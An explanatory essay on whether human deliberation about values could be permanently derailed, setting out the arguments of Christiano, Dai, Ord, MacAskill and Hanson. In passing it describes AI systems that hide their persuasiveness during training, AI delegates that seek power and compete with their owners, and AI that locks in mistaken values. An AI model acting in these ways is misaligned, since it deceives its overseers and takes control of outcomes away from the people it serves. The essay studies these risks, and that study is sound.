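# Could human deliberation be permanently derailed, and does that matter more than near-term harms?

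## What it would mean for human deliberation to be derailed

Human deliberation is how people work out, alone and together, what they want, what is true and how to reason better. Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that this process could go permanently wrong. Humanity might reach a mistaken view of what to value, through its own reasoning or someone else's persuasion, and never correct it. Some of them think this danger is at least as serious as near-term disasters. Critics reply that societies have recovered from bad ideas before, that nobody can foresee effects so far ahead, or that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help.

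The two sides are comparing losses that differ in severity and duration. A war or an epidemic kills people for a year, or for ten, and then it ends. The deaths are permanent, but the survivors rebuild. A mistaken belief may do less damage in any given year. Suppose a society wrongly holds that some class of beings cannot suffer, and nobody ever corrects it. The harm in one decade might be smaller than that of an epidemic, but it would keep accumulating. Whether the slow loss outweighs the sudden one depends on how likely it is, how long it would last and whether anyone can do much about it.

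### Deliberation and competition

Much of the vocabulary comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do). *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) uses "deliberation" for activities such as thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with other people, resolving disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. It uses "competition" for efforts to gain money, power or followers, such as building a business, running a political campaign, buying advertisements or fighting a war. Beliefs spread for different reasons in the two processes. People who deliberate adopt a view because they have come to believe it on reflection, whereas under competition a view can spread because its holders win or because it is catchy, and it would have spread just as well if it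 were false.

Christiano expects competition to speed up and grow more complex over the next hundred years, especially as AI systems begin to compete on people's behalf. He fears that this "may derail human deliberation". He proposes decoupling deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who wins.

Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either deliberation or competition, as Christiano admits. Nobody deliberates well in isolation, and hearing an argument from someone who takes it seriously is part of testing it. But in the same conversation, each speaker has a motive to leave things out, mislead and play on the other's fears. So nobody can sort human activities into deliberation and competition just by looking at them from outside, and a televised debate may be both at once. Christiano also sees some value in competition as a check on reasoning, since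 people whose reasoning has gone badly wrong tend to lose.

### A wrong verdict, a closed appeal and a court beyond reform

Three problems are easy to confuse: wrong beliefs, damage to the means of correcting them, and the permanent loss of any chance to correct them. A court illustrates the differences.

Suppose a court convicts an innocent woman. The mistake does harm, but a witness may come forward, her lawyer can appeal, and a higher court can free her. If the government then orders the higher court to stop hearing appeals, her conviction will stand, and so will every wrongful conviction after hers. The damage now extends beyond one verdict to the means of finding bad ones, though voters can still remove the government and reopen the court. Finally, suppose nobody can ever reform the court, because no legislature has power over it, people who object cannot organise, and schools teach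 that a verdict is true because the court gave it. The court's mistakes would then be permanent, including those nobody has noticed yet.

Human deliberation is derailed only if people permanently lose the ability to correct their collective mistakes. A mistake that is later corrected is a setback, and so is a period of decades in which mistakes go uncorrected, if the ability to correct them eventually returns. Much of the current alarm about propaganda or failing universities is about losing this ability. The alarm may be justified, but it takes a further argument to show that the loss would be permanent.

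The comparison needs some adjusting to fit a whole civilisation. For one thing, people may fail to correct a mistake either because they can't or because they never come to want to. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on these questions who replied to Christiano's post, described both cases: people who never "snap out of" a bad idea, and people who, once persuaded, tell their AI systems to make the idea permanent. A society whose members keep every legal power to reform its court but will never want to use it has derailed just as surely as one that has lost the power.

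An irreversible act can also derail deliberation, even when the means of finding errors still works. If the woman is hanged on Monday, a flawless appeal on Tuesday can't help her. A commenter under Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, describes a larger version of this problem. A student who trains for ten years as a doctor to make his parents proud can still leave if he finds in his first month that he hates the work. But once a civilisation has turned all the matter within its reach into whatever its theory of happiness prescribes, nobody is left to notice that the theory was wrong.

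Permanent derailment is worth fearing only if there is some reason to think that people are seriously mistaken now or will be later, because permanence is not a harm on its own. A court that could never be reformed would still convict no innocent people if its judges never erred. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), thinks it very likely that people are seriously mistaken already. The introduction to an interview with him, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who was an early proponent of universal democracy but also ranked the races by moral worth and saw no place for women in civil society. If one of the most careful moral thinkers of his century could make such errors, it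 would be surprising if people today made none.

Under this definition, whether a failure is a derailment depends on what happens afterwards, so nobody living through one could be certain of it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a dictatorship that takes over the whole world and looks permanent. Shortly afterwards, an observer might reasonably call it a permanent catastrophe, but there would still be some chance that the regime falls in a generation. People who say that humanity "has derailed" are therefore claiming more than anyone can know, because the most they could establish is that it probably has.

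### Permanent loss and the long reflection

The worry is part of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The strong version makes it the chief one. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, stated the strong version in the title of an interview, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters more than anything else*. The main argument is that humanity may last for a very long time, so the people alive today may be a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live.

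Longtermists give most of their attention to existential risks, which Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) lists extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, and describes all three as ways of getting "locked into a bad set of futures". More generally, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post on Ord's definitions, points out that he does not mean the word "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

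Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, explains why extinction alone is a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is early extinction. Some futures with people in them also seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose few survivors and their descendants never rise above subsistence, a world dictatorship that never falls, or a climate so altered that the Earth can only ever support a fraction of the people it could have. She adds that some philosophers do not think early extinction would be very bad, because they think nobody is wronged by never having existed, or because they care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. These philosophers can still think a permanent dictatorship would be very bad, and the same should hold for derailment, since many people may have to live in a derailed future.

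Derailment fits best under dystopia in Ord's list, though "dystopia" is slightly misleading because people in a derailed world might be comfortable and quite sure that things had turned out well. Dai says explicitly that a process of reflection that goes off course and settles on the wrong conclusions could count as an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill proposes a "long reflection" to avoid such an end. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, he describes a world that has reduced the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to almost nothing, and that has far more knowledge and technical power than ours. Before settling other stars or committing to any one kind of civilisation, perhaps ten billion people spend perhaps 10,000 years considering what is valuable. That is only a thousandth of one per cent of the time available if humanity has even a billion years ahead of it. MacAskill also likes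 the plan because people who disagree about everything else might agree to it, each expecting a fair and thorough inquiry to support their own view.

*What is existential security*, a forum post made up mostly of passages from Ord's book, sets out his three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low, then undertakes the reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. His arithmetic shows why security comes first. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries, the same length as MacAskill's reflection. The chance of getting through all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so a catastrophe would probably cut the reflection short. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on), the chance of never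 suffering a catastrophe would be slightly over 90 per cent.

In a reply to Dai's post, Ord says the long reflection would delay radical steps, such as building an AI system far more capable than any human or scattering humanity across the galaxy, but let people adopt other inventions as they judge them safe. He rejects some critics' reading of it as a ban on all new technology until philosophy is finished. The reflection he pictures would come before any such AI system, ideally last thousands of years, and have no formal structure. It would continue the untidy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has gone on for three thousand years. Dai doubts that humanity can make itself secure first and reflect afterwards. He thinks people are flawed enough that the reflection could itself be derailed in its early stages, so humanity would not be secure until most of the work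 was done. Ord still thinks his order is roughly right, but he grants that removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification.

### Measuring the loss

Dai put a question to Christiano that gives the dispute a common unit: what fraction of the future's total potential value will people lose by failing to deliberate correctly? Call this the share of value lost. Let V* be the value of the future if deliberation goes as well as it could, and V its value as things turn out, with everything except deliberation held equal. Then

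share of value lost = expected value of (V* − V) / V*

If derailment has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would forfeit 60 per cent of the future's potential value, the expected share lost is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. A future certain to fall 12 per cent short would give the same figure, so the figure alone does not distinguish a risk of a large loss from a certain smaller one. In their exchange, Dai put the share at more than half and Christiano guessed about a fifth.

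These figures are shares of value lost, which multiply a probability by a severity and have no time limit. They should not be compared directly with chances of catastrophe, such as Ord's estimate of one in six for total existential risk over the next hundred years, reported in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*. His estimate is the probability of an event.

The fraction also needs a zero point. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what the world would lose if humanity died out immediately and painlessly, so zero can be set at that outcome. A future worse than extinction then loses more than 100 per cent of the value. Errors that people correct take away very little as a fraction, even two centuries of cruelty at the start of a billion good years, however terrible those centuries were for the people who lived through them. The measure is therefore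 suited to comparing one long-run danger with another, but it cannot show, without further argument, that long-run dangers should come first.

### Near-term harm

A near-term harm is a harm to people alive now or within a few decades, whatever its later effects. Almost everything has later effects, so if the term covered only harms without them, almost nothing would qualify. Greaves imagines helping a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent dictatorship. Nobody could have foreseen this, and staying on the kerb was just as likely to lead to the same end.

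Some harms stay mostly within the near term. Greaves treats the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and COVID-19 as ordinary catastrophes, though she notes that the pandemic's damage to schooling, work and culture may go on for years after the deaths. Other events could both cause near-term harm and permanently derail deliberation. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people within days and might also prevent advanced civilisation from ever returning. A government that jails its critics harms them now, and if it came to rule the whole world and no one ever removed it, it would derail deliberation as well. Work to prevent such events addresses both concerns. People have to choose between them when money or effort could go either to reducing a harm with few lasting effects, such as a treatable disease, or to preventing a lasting danger that hurts hardly anyone yet.

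People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about the danger because they answer four questions differently. The first is what would count as an error. If some truths about value do not depend on anyone's opinion, a whole civilisation can be wrong without a single dissenter. If there are none, a society that is content with its values has missed something only by some other standard, perhaps what its members would have concluded under conditions they approved of. The second is whether an error could last, given that every society so far has had children, rivals and heretics who could challenge it. The third is how to weigh the historical evidence, which includes errors that somebody eventually recognised but not those that everyone still shares. The fourth, which remains even if the others are answered, is how much help for people alive today to give up for a slightly smaller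 chance of a permanent mistake.

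## The case that failed deliberation is among the largest long-run risks

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who worked on early cryptocurrency systems, expects humanity to lose more than half of its future's potential value by thinking badly. He based this estimate on a judgement, rather than a calculation, about how many ways deliberation can fail and how few of them anyone knows how to prevent. Its credibility therefore depends on how plausible those failures are.

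Dai has since become warier of giving numbers. After MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, Dai wrote that he was similarly pessimistic but too unsure how to quantify this to give a figure. MacAskill's estimate covers every way a surviving humanity could fall short, so it is not a second estimate of the loss from bad deliberation alone.

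### Reasoning without rivals

Christiano wants to shield deliberation from competition, but Dai suspects that deliberation got as far as it did because of competition. Today's epistemic norms, the shared standards for what counts as evidence and good argument, came out of the European Enlightenment. Dai thinks they spread largely because the societies that held them conquered others, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Competition could spread these norms without anyone understanding why they were good. If so, people may never have learned how to keep them without that pressure, and a rich and peaceful world could slowly lose them.

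Dai suggests two things that could push the norms off course. One is signalling: people profess beliefs partly to show others what kind of person they are, an idea he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. What impresses others changes as people copy one another, so standards of argument can drift as fashions in clothing do. The other is technology, such as cable news and social media, which upset older habits of argument without anyone intending it.

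A toy model shows what competition might be doing. Measure how far a society's norms are from good ones, and suppose that in each generation

new distance = r × old distance + a random push

where the pushes have a typical size of 1 and r is the fraction of the old error that survives. If rivals punish bad norms enough to make r equal to 0.9, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 and stays there. If nothing punishes them, r is 1, and the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of generations. It reaches 10 after a hundred generations and keeps growing.

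The model gives the same result whatever supplies the correction. If people can find their errors by argument alone, r stays below 1 without any wars, and the decay that Dai fears never gets far. He doubts that argument can do this by itself, because people think and speak in public largely to compete for jobs, allies and mates by showing intelligence, loyalty or wealth. He asks what happens to the motive for arguing well once AI systems do the competing.

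Christiano objected that there is little empirical support for permanent backsliding. Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence, since nobody can observe the far future, but pointed to backsliding he saw around him. In local policy debates, he said, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race or sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him were certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen through hacked voting machines and that the army or the Supreme Court would step in. One of them, whom he had trusted with a large part of his money, now feared he would die because he planned to get a COVID vaccine.

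These stories show that apparently sensible people can quickly start to think poorly. But they concern one man's acquaintances over a few years, and so far they describe setbacks rather than permanent failures.

AI could turn such a setback into a derailment. In the past, a generation that talked itself into a bad idea eventually died, and its children could drop the idea. Dai fears that people who hold a bad idea will ask their AI systems to lock it in, after which changing their minds would make no difference. Christiano, who is more hopeful about almost everything else here, counts this among his largest concerns about AI after alignment. The risk of lock-in also makes it more urgent to address the drift, because even if people later protect their deliberation from disruptive technology, they would be protecting whatever norms they had by then.

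### The Long Self-Correction

In 2026 Dai named his alternative the Long Self-Correction because he thought the existing names pointed at the wrong problem. "AI pause" leaves open what the pause is for, and "long reflection" suggests that people have mainly lacked time to think. More time won't by itself correct a faulty way of thinking, just as someone who adds a column of figures with a faulty rule for carrying will get the same wrong total after an hour as after a minute, and may be more confident in it.

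*The Long (Self-)Correction* lists eight flaws, which Dai picked because they look hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. People have no workable moral framework, since the main candidates (judging acts by their results, by rules or by the character they express) all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and understand too little about what philosophy is to know how to improve. Flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality and plausible systems of ideas such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism can all mislead them. Much of what they want, like status and power, is positional, meaning that one person gains it when another loses it, yet almost nobody discusses this when planning how to make the long-term future go well. Morality in practice is itself a kind of status game, and in most places careful philosophy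 lowers a person's standing in it. The eighth flaw is that people underrate the other seven and so rely on partial solutions, such as making AI systems obedient or making sure that the right company builds them first.

If the list is roughly right, aligning AI systems with what people want would not be enough, because those systems would also carry out people's mistakes. Dai concludes that humans cannot yet safely build or oversee powerful AI systems, or serve as the model for their values.

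Several readers challenged particular items. One defended the low status of philosophising as a Chesterton's fence, something nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. He argued that doing things usually beats theorising about them, and that a culture that gave its highest honours to reflection might get little done. Status also motivates most people to do anything at all. This is a good reason not to rush to change what earns status, but a weaker reason to think the current arrangement will serve a civilisation about to make irreversible choices, because a habit that suits everyday work could serve those choices badly.

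Dai does not propose to abolish status-seeking, but asks why effective altruism has no branch that openly works out how to use it for good. He admits that open talk of status may make people less altruistic. Another reader cited Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition, which runs competitive fellowships for students headed for consulting and finance and presents doing good as the prestigious career. Dai replied that he mostly wanted people to analyse where status and altruism diverge, rather than simply use status as an incentive.

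Dai's evidence of overconfidence is also open to dispute. He cites FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 exposed a huge fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had intended to give his fortune to effective altruist causes. The critic who defended the fence saw only fraud and bad incentives in the case. Another commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* went further and took FTX as proof that ordinary morality works, since following the rules would have prevented the disaster. Fraud and philosophical overconfidence can go together, because a man may break a rule because he trusts his own calculation of the greater good. But the collapse alone does not show that this happened, so FTX is weak support for Dai.

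Dai's other example is stronger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, for years planned to build the first advanced AI itself and make it friendly. The group was betting on its own strategic competence, and no fraud was involved. Dai says he warned the group's founder at the time that the plan would probably fail and backfire by encouraging a race. One reader replied that a critic would still have to show that less careful developers would not have raced anyway.

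Dai has some hope because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He thinks they might continue if they preserve the conditions for progress and give nobody the power to stop it permanently. One commenter attributed the progress to incentives. He argued that machines made slavery less useful to the rich and television made public decency more rewarding, while people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. If he is right, moral progress could reverse when incentives change. That would weaken Dai's hope and strengthen his fear, since the explanation resembles Dai's own account of how good epistemic norms spread.

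The flaws also explain why he thinks humanity will be secure only once the correction is largely done. A world could eliminate engineered plagues and nuclear weapons, settle down to think, and still go wrong without being attacked. In the second century of this reflection, a large majority might become convinced that it has found the true ethics, end the inquiry and start to rebuild the galaxy accordingly. Collective overconfidence could end a reflection in its early stages like this, or the reflection could drift towards a wrong conclusion that people then cannot escape.

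His plan therefore has no safe starting point. The early stages are the most dangerous because people would be most flawed then, and they would also have to judge when the work was finished. One commenter asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, suspected that nobody ever would, and considered the plan unworkable for that reason. Another proposed the easier goal of preventing irreversible changes. He argued that ordinary trial and error would then correct other mistakes, and that improving human nature would mostly limit the casualties along the way.

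### AI systems that lag at philosophy

Dai expects the wisdom of the leading AI systems to lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, which could keep them from making up for human weakness at philosophy. In June 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an interview with him on whether this gap must be dangerously large. He explains his reasoning in his written comments.

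Developers train AI systems with enormous amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, and software can check a mathematical proof line by line. No such test exists for a claim about what makes a life go well, and testing a strategy for the next century would take a century. Developers can't easily design a better test, because nobody has a good account of how philosophy makes progress when it does. Dai calls the search for such an account metaphilosophy. Without it, Dai argues, AI will speed up science, technology and the manipulation of people much more than the fields people need in order to use these things well.

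He thinks it could even slow philosophy down in absolute terms. A philosophical dispute branches like a tree, with arguments, objections, replies to the objections and so on. If every point gets three replies, the tenth round of replies alone contains 59,049. Nobody can read the whole tree, and philosophers who have read the same part of it still reach different conclusions. An AI system can add branches very easily. If it judges poorly which ones matter, people will have far more to read and no better idea of what to believe, and many will be tempted to let the system decide.

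However, Dai has also noted that AI might accelerate philosophy more than anything else, because philosophy, unlike science and technology, mostly does not have to wait for experiments. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog judges it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that people can get AI to do good philosophy, and considers the difficulty of verifying answers the largest part of the challenge. The two writers agree about this obstacle but differ over how likely developers are to overcome it.

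Even if someone built a system with superhuman philosophical ability, people might not recognise that ability. Another Forethought interview discussed this problem and the danger that developers will select against moral conclusions they find weird and so lock in something mediocre. If a trading company had trained an AI adviser in 1700, its directors would probably have treated any advice to free every slave as a fault and trained it away.

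### The sincere adviser with a wrong answer

An AI system could derail deliberation without any hidden aim. Suppose a friendly, honest and extremely persuasive system mistakenly concludes that digital minds cannot suffer. It convinces people with excellent arguments, and they build an economy on the labour of billions of such minds. They would have committed a vast cruelty in good faith.

Ordinary training could easily produce such an adviser. The obvious way to improve a system's philosophy is to have professional philosophers grade its arguments, but this rewards whatever convinces them, including some well-made false arguments. One possible remedy is to have the system practise on questions with provable answers and penalise it whenever a human judge approves an argument that is provably wrong. This is meant to make it worse at persuading people of falsehoods in general. But it might learn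 only to hide its persuasiveness during training, and nobody knows whether the lesson would carry over to ethics, where no proof is available.

The damage would extend beyond particular false beliefs to people's ability to learn from arguments. Experts normally treat their own conviction as evidence. Suppose that one in ten new theses in ethics is true, and that a good philosopher accepts 80 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A thesis that convinces her then has a 47 per cent chance of being true. Now suppose an AI system argues for every thesis so well that she accepts 95 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. A thesis that convinces her now has only about a 10.5 per cent chance of being true, barely more than before she heard the argument, so her conviction is almost worthless as evidence. If she realises this, the sensible response is to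 stop trusting arguments, but then she can't learn from the good ones either. Small groups whose members trust one another might go on deliberating, but they could not pass on what they learned to outsiders who had good reason to suspect manipulation.

Having a second system argue the opposite case would help only if people could tell which side had the better argument, and that ability is in doubt.

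A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* credited much of society's moral progress to ideas spreading through a network of people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. He worried that a few very prolific AI systems, each inclined to give much the same answer every time, would come to dominate the network. A mistake in one of them could then reach everybody at once. Dai also has the opposite worry, that AI systems will tell different people whatever suits them. He has wondered what answers Elon Musk gets when he asks Grok, his own company's system, philosophical questions.

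Dai's preferred solution is a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, which he thinks must be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing on the right way to deliberate about values. But a brilliant mistake might also convince everyone, and the people it convinced would struggle to tell it from a correct theory. They would have to check the theory by some means other than how convincing it is, and nobody has yet described one.

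### The argument from neglect

Whatever the size of the danger, very few people are working on it. Dai said in 2021 that approximately nobody was working on metaphilosophy or studying how to define manipulation, make agreements against it, or spread good epistemic norms. Two years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he was still asking why so few others were working on metaphilosophy.

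Christiano conceded much of this. He rated the value lost to bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that total investment in the problem was 10 to 100 times lower. He called this a strong prima facie case for longtermists to prioritize it, though he would give it less priority than Dai would. His concession carries some weight because alignment is his own field.

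Suppose the two problems matter equally and each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress on either. An extra dollar then does 10 to 100 times as much good on the neglected problem, where spending is 10 to 100 times lower. The assumption of equal progress is the weak point, because people may neglect a problem when nobody knows how to make headway on it, and metaphilosophy could well be such a problem. Christiano's ratio of 10 to 100 is also a guess from 2021.

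Dai would rather have most philosophers make the hardest questions understandable to AI researchers and decision-makers, many of whom cannot yet see that there is a problem. He calls attacking the questions directly very hard and probably not the best use of most philosophers' time. The objection from difficulty has less force against the more modest task of explaining them.

Dai's larger request, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, is for a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Without one, he thinks people will probably fail to reduce at least one serious risk to an acceptable level, even if AI never seizes power. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, since protecting it may require understanding consciousness.

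The critic who defended the status fence thinks Dai has overlooked the real bottleneck, large-scale coordination, which Dai left off his list of eight flaws and mentioned only in a parenthesis. The critic argues that poor coordination has to be fixed first, because people need to coordinate both to contain the risks and to correct themselves at all, and the slow response to climate change shows how badly they do it. The objection is especially damaging to the proposal for a pause, because every government and company able to train the most powerful systems would have to hold back for decades, including those that think Dai is wrong.

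Dai's partial answer is that a pause now would create institutions and a precedent that make later pauses easier. Some people who share his concerns would rather pause later, once AI is capable enough to help with the problems, because a pause then might do ten times as much good. Dai replies that by then the systems will probably be good at the wrong things. But he concedes that if the world is willing to pause only once, and briefly, it is unclear when it should.

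## The case that deliberation recovers if it is protected and given time

Christiano's plan for protecting deliberation doesn't depend on a pause. He is open to halting competition while people think, but he considers this too uncertain and distant to rely on and wants something that works in the meantime. Ord would delay the most dangerous technologies for as long as the thinking takes. Both men expect deliberation to go fairly well if people keep it safe, and both have to deal with rivals who gain by not waiting.

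### Competing through delegates

Christiano explains his plan with two rivals, Alice and Bob, who don't yet know what they want or how to settle their disagreements. They could agree to a truce while they think, but a ban on fighting isn't enough, because Bob could build factories during the truce and be stronger when it ends. Alice would also have to make him stop any economic development that could give him an advantage later, and he would demand the same of her.

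Alice and Bob could instead compete now and think later, or leave the thinking to their descendants. But years of competing would change them. If Alice spent thirty years trying to beat Bob before sitting down to think with him, the struggle would shape whatever she concluded.

Trustworthy AI systems would make it much easier to separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob each have an AI delegate compete for them. The delegate makes money, fights wars if it must and keeps its owner safe. Alice's own efforts soon add so little to her delegate's that she loses nothing by spending her time thinking. Once she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells the delegate how to use the influence it has gained. If both delegates protect their owners well enough, Alice's and Bob's conclusions will depend very little on who was winning while they deliberated.

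The plan relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that a delegate with better aims can do whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources. The two would have to differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

The argument also relies on alignment. If the only effective delegates are AI systems that seek power for themselves, Alice has to use one or lose to Bob, and Bob is in the same position. Eventually the delegates compete with their owners as well, and the world ends up pursuing whatever goals the most capable systems happen to have. What humanity does with its future would then be determined by which aims are easiest to engineer into a machine that makes money.

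Even an aligned delegate can only serve intentions that its owner has. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that Alice may have none in a strange enough situation. For example, her delegate might ask whether to accept a settlement that merges it with Bob's delegate. She would then have to think about the conflict under pressure, which the plan was supposed to spare her. A fast and complicated conflict could raise such questions constantly.

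Christiano had in mind ten years or more of deliberation by ordinary biological humans, perhaps up to a generation, and later conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that some people would keep thinking for years or decades, under agreements made quickly beforehand so that they would not lose out by being slow. He wants people to change themselves slowly even if technology allows faster change. He trusts moral change that involves many people talking, gradually adjusting their norms, and raising new generations.

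### How competition gets back in

A delegate can protect Alice from Bob's armies, but she still has to hear his arguments if they are to learn from each other. Each then has a motive to become cleverer faster than the other, to manipulate or to resist manipulation, and in their hurry they may rely on AI systems they have no good reason to trust. Christiano suggests that they could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. If they separated, they would lose each other's insights, and when they met again neither could be sure that the other had not decided to deceive. Rules about persuasion would also hurt some people, such as those with money for advertising or with opinions that sound best in a shouting match, who might use those advantages to block the rules. Christiano does not expect to separate deliberation from competition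 completely in the case of persuasion.

A shift in power can also prevent a fair agreement. Before either knows who will win, both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. But they talk at a comfortable pace while their delegates compete at full speed, and it becomes clear that Alice has won before they have agreed on anything. She then no longer has a selfish reason to promise. To avoid this, they could quickly make a minimal agreement to stay ignorant of the result until they have finished talking. They could also agree to divide everything later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who won. Christiano admits that these ideas are weird, and he worries less about this problem than about persuasion.

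He also shares some of Dai's unease about losing the discipline of competition. Suppose Alice never thinks about what her resources are for. Bob's community reasons so badly that it gets its facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions. Charlie is so careless that he will eventually build a dangerous AI system or drive himself mad. Normally all of them would lose ground to more careful people, but in a perfectly decoupled world they would keep their share of the future.

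Christiano would therefore keep some competition where losing does little harm, for instance between states trying to be the best place to live. He also considers temporarily restricting what people may do until they have shown a reasonably high level of competence. But somebody would have to decide who is competent, and rivals would compete for that job.

### How much would still be lost

Christiano guesses that bad deliberation will lose us a fifth of the future's value. About 10 per cent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to "hard" ones. Competition might halve the loss from easy failures but would do nothing about most of the hard ones. On these figures, giving up the discipline of competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's value, which is a small loss if the alternative is a future whose values depend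 on who wins. If Dai is right to suspect that competition did much to correct bad deliberation in the past, the loss could be several times larger.

Christiano thinks the easy failures come mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view, rather than from poor reasoning as such. Suppose a man of thirty joins a political movement and, in his first enthusiasm, orders his AI system to spend his fortune on the cause for ever and to ignore anything he says later. Without the order, he might have left the movement at forty and taken his money with him. Christiano therefore favours restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, and he accepts that this is paternalistic. As a precedent, courts refuse to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery.

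Christiano thinks totalitarianism accounts for only a small part of this risk, though people often discuss the danger in those terms. He isn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse in this respect than a global democracy, where a large majority may be as eager as any dictator to make its convictions permanent.

The restriction conflicts with another part of his plan. The promise that Alice and Bob should make before they know who will win is also a binding commitment, and it is useless if the winner can cancel it. A workable rule would have to allow that promise and forbid the young man's order. It might let people commit to how they will share resources, but not commit never to reconsider. In practice, though, a treaty that founds a new community could easily include both kinds of commitment.

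Dai asked why Christiano's figures were so low. They imply that almost everyone will eventually "snap out of" any bad idea, and Dai wondered whether Christiano had seen something that Dai had not, knew of relevant history, or had a mechanism in mind.

Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had considered an example that favours Dai. Communist China may have changed course only because it was failing at basic material problems, in which case a rich world without such failures could stay wrong for longer. He didn't see much evidence for this. He also noted that violence and insecure property seem essential to many scenarios with a lot of backsliding, and that a decoupled world would have much less of either. This is a reason to expect fewer people to adopt bad ideas under protection, but it doesn't explain how people who already hold them would drop them. Christiano's optimism therefore still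 lacks the mechanism Dai asked for.

### Three thousand years of untidy progress

Ord gave his own grounds for optimism after Dai published *The Long (Self-)Correction* in July 2026. One is that the reflection would continue three thousand years of untidy progress. For much of that time, only a tiny number of people, often out of touch with one another, had both the ability and the freedom to think about moral questions. If they made progress in those conditions, a safe world with billions of educated people should be able to make more. Ord claims that the process should succeed if people remove the traps where it could get stuck and give it enough time.

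He would still put security before deliberation, but he expects the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them as they deliberate.

He wants no formal structure partly for the same reason. Nobody designed the progress of the last three thousand years, and a formal process could increase the chance of getting stuck. If a world assembly adopted a charter defining which arguments count and how large a majority ends the inquiry, a mistake in the charter could spoil everything that followed. A loose process avoids that risk because it has no charter, but it also has no rule to stop a confident majority from ending the inquiry early, which is one of the failures Dai fears most.

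Ord sees Dai's plan as compatible with his own. The flaws Dai identifies are largely weaknesses in people's abilities, and Ord would have people correct them during the reflection while gaining scientific knowledge about what is achievable and what each route would require people to give up. He sympathizes with Dai's pessimism but doesn't fully accept it. For example, he isn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful, since it needs a standard of comparison.

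The historical record supports Ord less strongly than it may seem to. If each century carried a 2 per cent chance of a permanent wrong turn, humanity would still have had a 55 per cent chance of getting through thirty centuries without one, so a clean record would be unsurprising. But its chance of getting through another hundred centuries of reflection would be only 13 per cent. Past generations also had no AI systems that could make their mistakes permanent. The record is good evidence that people can make moral progress under poor conditions, but much weaker evidence that future traps will take hold slowly.

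### What would have to wait

Robin Hanson, the economist whom Dai cites on signalling, attacked the whole plan in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that many small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to broad, deep changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Cities came to depend on cars, for instance, because people bought cars, builders put up suburbs and shops moved to the edge of town, without any council planning the result. Undoing it now would mean rebuilding the cities. To prevent irreversible change for centuries, somebody would have to supervise choices like these. That takes much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

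He also suggests that after centuries in which little changed except the philosophical debate, many people would come to see a static society as proper and even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, and the reflection might last for ever, causing the lock-in that the plan was meant to avoid.

In his replies under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this kind of argument a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed a total ban. Only radical steps would wait, until people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. Meanwhile, he says, they could build narrower tools such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software.

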